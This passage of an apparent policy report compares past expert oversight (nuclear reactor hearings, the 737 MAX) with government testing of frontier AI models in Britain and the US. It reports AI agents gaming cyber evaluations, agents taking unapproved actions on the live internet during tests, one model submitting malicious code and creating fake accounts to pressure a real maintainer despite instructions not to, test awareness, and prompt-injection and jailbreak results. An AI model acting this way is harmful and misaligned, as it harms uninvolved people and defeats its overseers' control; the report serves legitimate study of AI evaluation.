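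Park and Thacher, who wrote for an activist magazine and would have liked a tougher result, doubted that other cities could count on repeating this. A different city manager might have appointed a more deferential board. They also thought the board members could be critical partly because dissenting scientists lived nearby and were willing to testify. If every expert had worked for Harvard, the board might have learned much less from 75 hours of testimony.

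### The hearings on reactor cooling

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had plenty of experts, but it was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and licensing reactors. It also had too few staff to handle licensing. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, according to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

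Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel will overheat and may melt. Engineers had designed these systems largely with simplified computer calculations. In late 1970 and early 1971 they tested the idea in Idaho on a model with a nine-inch-long core, and steam pressure forced about 90% of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that the real systems would fail. But the calculations had not predicted this result, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was relying on similar calculations to license full-sized reactors. The AEC withheld news of the tests even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

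In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which every reactor in operation or up for a licence could meet. The Union of Concerned Scientists, based at MIT, challenged them. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account from about 1974, describes how little the challengers knew at first. Henry Kendall, a physicist who became their main technical expert, later admitted he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of reactor. His colleague Dan Ford was an economics graduate in his twenties. They visited the AEC's laboratories and taught themselves from its reports, which were not secret but had few readers.

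They found that the calculations behind the rules assumed that the fuel rods would keep their shape during an accident. In AEC-funded experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, rods had swollen, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the rules allowed. Swollen rods could block the channels that carried the emergency water. Kendall calculated from Oak Ridge's data that about 85% of the rods might block at least 70% of a channel. The laboratory's associate director confirmed that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy. The AEC had stopped paying for those experiments in June 1971, the month it issued the rules.

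The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened national hearings on emergency core cooling in January 1972 to avoid fighting over the issue plant by plant. Ford and Kendall (1974) report in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that the AEC's own employees sat on the hearing board. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of electricity companies and sixty citizens' groups, for whom the Union of Concerned Scientists handled technical matters. Industry lawyers objected to Ford questioning witnesses because he had never studied physics at college. One board member called him an "instant expert", but the board provisionally allowed him to question them.

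The AEC released internal memos after the citizens' groups threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who ran the branch that assessed these systems, had warned before the rules came out that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. Colmar told the hearing that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason". Other documents arrived in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a sheet of advice for the agency's witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy."

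Under cross-examination, Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that had written the rules, testified that a 20% change in one variable, which was within the uncertainty of measurement, might leave an approved system unable to prevent a meltdown. The head of the task force, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed but admitted that Lauben understood the problem better. An Oak Ridge metallurgist said that many colleagues shared his doubts about the rules, and he read out 28 names when a lawyer asked him to back this up. Ford then questioned Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor programme and had defended the rules in writing, but Shaw could not name any document he had consulted.

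When a lawyer for Westinghouse asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more about emergency cooling than Ford and Kendall, they replied that the people at Oak Ridge did. Kendall said the trouble was that "they are not heard". Outsiders could speak freely, but an engineer at an AEC laboratory risked losing his job. Rosen had lost his post before the hearings began. The manager of the Idaho safety programme lost his after testifying that Shaw's office censored reports, though officials said the two were unconnected.

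The AEC issued its final rules in December 1973, almost two years after the hearings opened. They were slightly stricter, and lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic" because he wanted experimental proof that the systems worked. Halfway through the hearings, the AEC had told its licensing boards to ignore the issue and go ahead with 17 new plants.

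The hearings changed the agency more than they changed the rules. In May 1973 the AEC's new chair, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw, who resigned a few weeks later. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. The hearings were one of several reasons for abolishing the AEC. Congress also wanted to reorganise energy research after the oil crisis.

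Kendall may have been too pessimistic about the cooling systems. Years of further experiments suggested that the 1973 rules overstated how hot the fuel would get, and in 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic calculations. But the AEC did not have that evidence in 1971, and it had licensed reactors as if it did. Both sides had also concentrated on breaks in large pipes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of a reactor core melted after water escaped through a valve that had stuck open and operators who misread the situation turned down the emergency cooling.

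### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, because it cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this work, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The Boeing employees were supposed to act for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries.

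Boeing had a strong interest in persuading the FAA that the MAX was much like earlier 737s, since pilots could then switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed that training. But the MAX's bigger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

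The FAA knew early on about a mild version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were meant to represent the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. In interim findings quoted by Good Morning America, congressional investigators concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training.

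In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, where a faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about the software. The following year, however, a jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

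The FAA approved the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018 a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reported.

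Boeing's secrecy only partly explains the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In other disputes, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Some of those experts had wanted the MAX's rudder cables better protected against debris from a broken engine.

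The House committee's final report blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its management for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight" (quoted in House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The inspector general's separate inquiry also found that important facts had not reached the people who needed them. This second finding matters because Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and a reader might suspect it of favouring regulation.

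Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change a plane's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf and give that employee an FAA adviser. The law forbids managers from interfering with these employees' work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating decisions on critical new features.

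The law kept delegation but tried to make it easier to check. It also set up an expert panel to review how manufacturers used their delegated powers. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against employees who raised concerns.

### How far the comparison reaches

Expertise mattered in all of these cases, but it does not explain why some went better than others. The AEC and the FAA employed far more specialists than the city of Cambridge. Some of those specialists saw the problems but their managers overruled them, and others never received the information they needed. In Cambridge and at the core cooling hearings, people with much less knowledge could question the experts in person, and other experts were there to contradict a bad answer. Nobody questioned Boeing about MCAS in that way until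 after the crashes.

Asilomar fits this pattern less well, because outsiders had almost no say there. But its participants came from many rival laboratories and were willing to embarrass each other, as Anderson did. Their agreement also went straight to a public body that could make it a condition of grants. The companies that signed the self-policing pact of September 2026 also have rivals, but no funder that could hold them to it in this way.

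These cases cannot show how often insiders or outsiders get things right. They are famous and well documented because something went wrong or because people fought about them in public. The FAA was delegating certification work during the same decades in which American airline travel became much safer, but software approvals that cause no trouble don't lead to hearings. Citizens' boards that achieved nothing are just as easy to overlook.

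AI also differs in ways that make an outsider's job harder. The Cambridge board took about four months, a short time compared with the years that biologists would spend on the research. New AI models can come out within weeks of each other, so a board that started from nothing with each one would always be out of date. The scientists at Asilomar came from 13 countries, whereas a handful of companies build frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them best. Independent witnesses are therefore harder to find, though an inspector would have fewer places to visit.

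Ford and Kendall could also do most of their work with a library of unclassified government reports and some physics. The equivalent records in AI belong to the developers, and even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on OpenAI for computing. The reactor scientists could not melt a full-sized core to see what would happen, but AI testers can attack the same model thousands of times without hurting anyone, as long as the test environment contains it. OpenAI's test environment failed to do so in July 2026.

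## Testing models inside government: the UK AI Security Institute

The British government has tried to build something more lasting than the panel of nine residents that Cambridge, Massachusetts, convened in 1976 to settle one dispute. In early 2023 the government employed almost nobody who could test a frontier model, so Schmidt's remarks that spring about ignorant officials applied to Britain as well as the United States. It now has a team of specialists, the AI Security Institute, which tests developers' models before their release. If this team is competent, it is hard to maintain that nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible.

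### Recruiting the testers

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that was "surprising even to them". That November, at the AI Safety Summit, Sunak announced a government body to test the technology.

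The AI Security Institute hired quickly. Between October 2023 and February 2024, it took on 23 researchers, recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and began testing models before release, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. That period ended less than nine months after Schmidt's interview with NBC. By May 2024, the technical team had more than 30 researchers.

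On its website, the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, while the *New York Times* counted roughly 100 employees in total. Both figures date from around mid-2026, so at least one must be imprecise, but the technical team has probably at least doubled since May 2024.

Many of the institute's senior staff came from the firms whose models they now test. Between them, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Like Robinson, they took their knowledge with them. Others came from universities or the intelligence services. Xander Davies, a computer scientist who leads a red team, joined after Harvard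 instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

The government hired them without matching the industry's pay. The Star reports that staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and that many turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some call the work a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave, perhaps for an AI developer.

Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion when he described the sale as "expensive". His decision covered only his own shareholding. The institute is part of a government department, so its staff are subject to the civil service's general rules on private interests and later jobs. Its public description lists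 where its leaders used to work, but doesn't include rules on who may test a former employer's models or how soon.

### Money, computers and software

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, several times what its American counterpart receives. The *New York Times* reports a figure of £360 million, which would last about five and a half years at that rate. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. That computing helps with research on models that anyone can download, but much less with research on models whose weights developers keep private.

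A tester also needs software that gives a model its tasks, lets it use tools, records what it does and marks the results. The institute wrote its own, called Inspect, and released it for free in April 2024. Inspect can have a second AI model grade the answers, which saves time when thousands of them are in ordinary prose. *Our 2025 year in review*, by Beaumont (2025), who was then the institute's director, reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its companion tools. In 2026 the institute released more of its working methods as an "engineering playbook". Some of what its testers know is tacit and can't be written into software, but another country setting up a testing team can at least start with working tools.

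### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute's hardest published test took place on a simulated company network called Zero Energy and involved three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The institute has to negotiate for access to models before it can test them, because no British law requires developers to provide it. The British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. For this test, the institute had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Ordinary customers cannot get such a version, but the institute needs it because it cannot measure a model's ability to attack a network if the model refuses to try.

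Designing the task took much longer than running it. The institute used to rely on public hacking puzzles, in which the model exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented a defender's monitoring. So the institute began building cyber ranges, whole simulated networks. In the early ones, the designers planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to discover.

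The examiners planted no attack route in Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Without a planted route, a success is more convincing because the model must have found a way in that its examiners had not prepared. But a failure is harder to interpret, because if every model had failed, the institute could not have been sure whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

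Most evaluations also need a human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the same task. For an earlier range, The Last Ones, the institute estimated that a skilled person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Some press coverage of Zero Energy contrasted the five months of human work with the model's best time of about five hours. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A proper baseline would be the time human attackers take to get into the same network.

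The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 runs from 10 to 13 November. A typical run took 15.4 hours, so several must have overlapped. GPT-6 Astra also had 12 runs, but an unrelated fault cut one of them short. Repetition matters because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Scoring a range is simple in principle, since the model either completes the attack or does not, but the score does not show how the model did it. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, so testers also have to study the transcripts, and the institute has written software to help them find the parts worth reading. In Zero Energy, testers saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in the earlier ranges.

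The institute shares the problems it finds with the developer, which can then try to fix them before launch. Its findings also go to national security agencies and inform government policy, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Leung's second job gives the institute a direct route to the prime minister. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for customers who want fuller access. The company published its own safety assessment of the model on 17 November, four days after the institute finished testing.

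The institute published its results in a summary and a technical report on 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale.

### Results on hacking ability

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. The table gives some later results. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

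| Range | Model | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in later tests |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's ability. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%, so GPT-5.5 may not have improved between its two sets of attempts. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much stronger evidence, and imply a rate above about 74% under the same conditions.

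Those conditions favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though they still had no passwords. The results are therefore evidence that the models can move through a hardened network once they have a foothold, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately. It describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that completes every run may be capable of more.

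OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The institute concluded that its results support the rating because the Astra models had met the second condition. A sceptic could argue that the test network was only partly hardened, since nobody was defending it.

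The agreement is useful to anyone who doubts OpenAI's word, but it is a fairly easy test of the institute's independence. A developer has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own model, and agreeing with a developer that rates its model as dangerous is easier than contradicting one that calls its model safe.

The institute can also make comparisons that no single developer can, because it tests unreleased models from competing companies on the same tasks. Anthropic's engineers, for example, do not normally get to examine an OpenAI model before launch. The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 used 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute has also found that two recent Chinese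 models, which anyone can download, perform about as well at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. A minister deciding how much time hospitals have to improve their defences would find this comparison more useful than any one company's account of its own product.

### The cost of a fair test

An AI model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many it can use on each attempt. A cap saves money, but it can stop a model that was about to succeed. The institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its earlier hacking tests and has allowed up to 50 million for harder tasks. In July 2026 it reported that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*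 (2026) reported that developers and governments that rely on low-budget tests could underestimate a model when deciding whether to release it.

This finding means that a failed test, including one of the institute's own, is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete Zero Energy, but the institute accepts that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The finding also helps explain why a public evaluator needs its own budget, since one that runs out of credits may report a reassuring result only because it could not afford more testing.

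For Zero Energy, however, five months of work by security specialists must have cost far more than the tokens. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so all 23 completed runs would have cost about $7,000 if those figures were typical. The institute already needs a new range, because the models solved this one the first time it was used. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

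The institute had underestimated progress before. It measures progress by how long a human expert would need to complete the hacking tasks that models can do. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. The institute measured existing models well enough to notice that its forecasts were wrong. The pace also surprised the executives who met Sunak in 2023, so the institute's forecasting errors are a poor reason to prefer insiders.

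### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the widest view of the institute's work, drawing on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Its numbers are a year old and models have since advanced, but its methods are still informative. To test scientific knowledge, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models began to outscore the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best of them beat the experts' biology score by about 60%, which works out to a score of roughly 61%.

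Laboratory work takes more than knowledge of this kind, so the institute also tested whether models could write usable instructions for experiments and help people fix experiments that had gone wrong. For some questions, it runs trials comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. This testing requires biologists and social scientists as well as machine-learning engineers.

The institute also tests whether models can complete longer tasks on their own. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Each model usually attempted each task ten times. Readers cannot repeat the most sensitive tests because the institute keeps the details secret to prevent misuse. The report does not rank particular developers.

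The institute comes closer to contradicting developers when it tests their safeguards. It has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, though some take far more effort to exploit than others. For some kinds of dangerous request, its experts had to work 40 times as long to get past the safeguards of one model as they did with another released six months earlier. Outsiders could therefore measure how much some developers' safeguards had improved.

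In the spring of 2026, before the release of GPT-5.5, the institute's red team took about six hours to find a way past the model's safeguards against helping hackers. These public employees had found a weakness that OpenAI's own staff had missed or had not yet fixed. Davies told the *New York Times* that companies try to fix such problems and report back. Beaumont wrote that the institute had uncovered dozens of weaknesses in earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks.

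These results refute the strongest version of Schmidt's claim. Davies's team understood GPT-5.5 well enough to make it do something that OpenAI had tried to prevent. The institute succeeded partly by hiring people from the industry, which a defender of Schmidt could cite as support for his claim. But those hires also show that a government can recruit people with the necessary knowledge, and for less than the industry pays.

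### The July 2026 incident

The institute's worst known mistake came in the same month as OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, some of the AI agents it was testing had been acting against real people and organisations. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of finding it and made it public a week later.

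The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, as a real attacker would have, and had switched off some safety filters, so the agents did not escape from a sealed environment. It ran the hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unapproved action on the live internet. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that this caused no real-world harm.

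The institute had some warning that agents could be hard to contain. In April its engineers had put an open-source agent in a closed environment on their research platform and taken precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. The institute's expertise and public ownership did not prevent the July incident, just as OpenAI's expertise had not prevented its own.

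The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Before resuming most of them, it tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and the environments they run in (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The Zero Energy tests in November ran without internet access, but they contained the set-up error that gave the models a head start. The error shows that the institute's engineers still make mistakes, though its effects were confined to the simulation.

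Its researchers then investigated why the model had attacked. In its recorded reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the model's summary of its progress from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They separately asked it whether an attack would do harm. With 16 such additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

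The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios based on its own accident and used them to test eight recent models, including some from other developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks in 29.2% of its simulations.

Järviniemi and colleagues were also limited in what they could find out as outsiders. They suspected that Anthropic's safety training had worked better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks, but could not check this because they lacked Anthropic's detailed information about the training. They also had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of the experiments re-creating the incident, because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

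The institute and Anthropic exchanged findings, and each published its own analysis. The institute was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. An evaluator is easier to trust when it lets outsiders examine its own failure, although the institute could have kept the transcripts to itself.

### Voluntary access and no power to block

Developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) praise its record but warn that its access to unreleased models has been under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer could refuse access, offer a weaker version of the model or allow only a few days for testing. The European Union has given itself legal powers to demand access, but Britain has not.

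An evaluator that will need a developer's permission again has a reason to avoid annoying it. The institute doesn't seem timid in its published work. It has found fault with every system it tested, and it named GPT-6 Astra when it reported unapproved attacks. But it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can't tell how often it has withheld embarrassing findings.

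The institute describes itself as having more access than other accounts suggest. It claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches to building AI, and it has tested the systems some companies use to monitor models inside the firm, which regulators otherwise find very hard to see. The *New York Times* reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained and created. Both accounts could be true if access varies between projects, but the institute does lack some information about training, as the unanswered question about Mythos 5 shows.

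Hiring from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also risks cultural capture, though so far it has not stopped the staff from breaking those companies' safeguards. If they have absorbed their former employers' outlook, that outlook is more likely to affect what they choose to study than how they judge the results. Much of their work is on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and developers also treat cyber and biological threats as priorities. But the institute has also studied political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on AI, topics the industry has less reason to want publicized.

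The institute's greatest limit is that it has no say over whether a model goes on sale, and it does not appear to want one. In October 2026 it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped instead to help the industry develop technical standards. That may help to keep developers cooperative, since they have less to fear from an institute that cannot block a release.

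The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how the work was divided between the institute and OpenAI. The institute found that the model could take over a hardened network in every run when its safeguards were off. OpenAI decided which safeguards would be enough, who could have the less restricted version, and when to start selling it. The Zero Energy tests could not show whether those safeguards work, because the institute had tested the model without them. After the results came out, the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their defences, but this advice placed no limit on the model.

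## Keeping a public evaluator funded, staffed and independent: the United States

Britain built a team of testers in under a year, but a government can also lose its experts, as the US Congress did in 1995 when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress had created the office in 1972 so that members would depend less on the executive branch and industry for technical advice. Over about two decades, its staff wrote some 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

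OTA stayed bipartisan mainly because of its design. Its governing board had 12 members of Congress, split equally between the parties and between the chambers. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, often including companies, and the report set out options without recommending one. Even so, the Pentagon wanted OTA to withdraw a 1984 paper by the physicist Ashton Carter. The paper concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to guide policy, while President Reagan was promoting one. OTA had outside experts review the paper and stood by it.

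Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year. Some of them thought it leaned left, and others complained that its studies arrived too late to be useful. Its board was evenly divided between the parties, but that could not save it because the majority party controlled the budget. Nothing fully replaced OTA, though the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it.

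### Three names in three years

The federal government's AI testers work in the Commerce Department, which set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for measurement standards. In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of that year it had published the results of tests it ran with its British counterpart on a model from each company.

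Biden had created the institute by executive action, so his successor could change it in the same way. Trump scrapped Biden's requirement that developers share their safety test results with the government. In February 2025 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left, and news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Such a cut hits a new organisation hardest, because most of its staff are recent hires. Even the threat of dismissal gives an engineer a good reason to accept a job offer from a developer.

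In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre's new mandate focused on national security and foreign AI, but its staff kept testing models.

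In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so the testers did not need DeepSeek's permission. They compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The testers also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read during ordinary tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

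A company choosing a model could use these results, and DeepSeek was unlikely to publish them itself. But they are weak evidence of the centre's independence, because they pleased the American developers and Lutnick, who presented them as proof of American dominance.

The centre's access to American models grew in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By October it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence"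 instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress has never given the centre much money. It provided $10 million to set up the institute in 2024, when NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10%, according to ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). Biden asked for $50 million for the following year, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). The appropriation for 2026 was still no more than $10 million.

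Sources put the centre's current budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, counts the $10 million that Congress appropriated for 2026 plus half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, because the loan is spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts only the annual allocation. The table compares both figures with estimates of what the centre needs, including one from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

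| Amount per year | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre's annual allocation | ABC News |
| $15 million | The allocation plus half of the loan | IFP |
| $26 million | A minimal centre that runs basic evaluations | IFP |
| $27 million | Trump's budget request for 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre in preparing for advanced AI | IFP |
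| $67–155 million | An enlarged centre, which would also cost $155–275 million to set up | Federation of American Scientists |

Most of this money would pay for staff. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 and leave almost nothing for computing. By IFP's method, computing would take only about $6 million of the $84 million. That may be too little, given the British institute's finding that tests on a small budget can underrate a model.

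IFP reached its estimate by listing the centre's tasks, comparing staff numbers with those of similar bodies and talking to people at evaluation organisations, who may tend to think that evaluations need more money. The $84 million also includes non-testing work, such as representing the United States on international standards bodies. About $38 million of it is for building and running evaluations, not counting computing, contractors and support staff. Even so, the centre's current budget is well below the estimate for a minimal version. IFP notes that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

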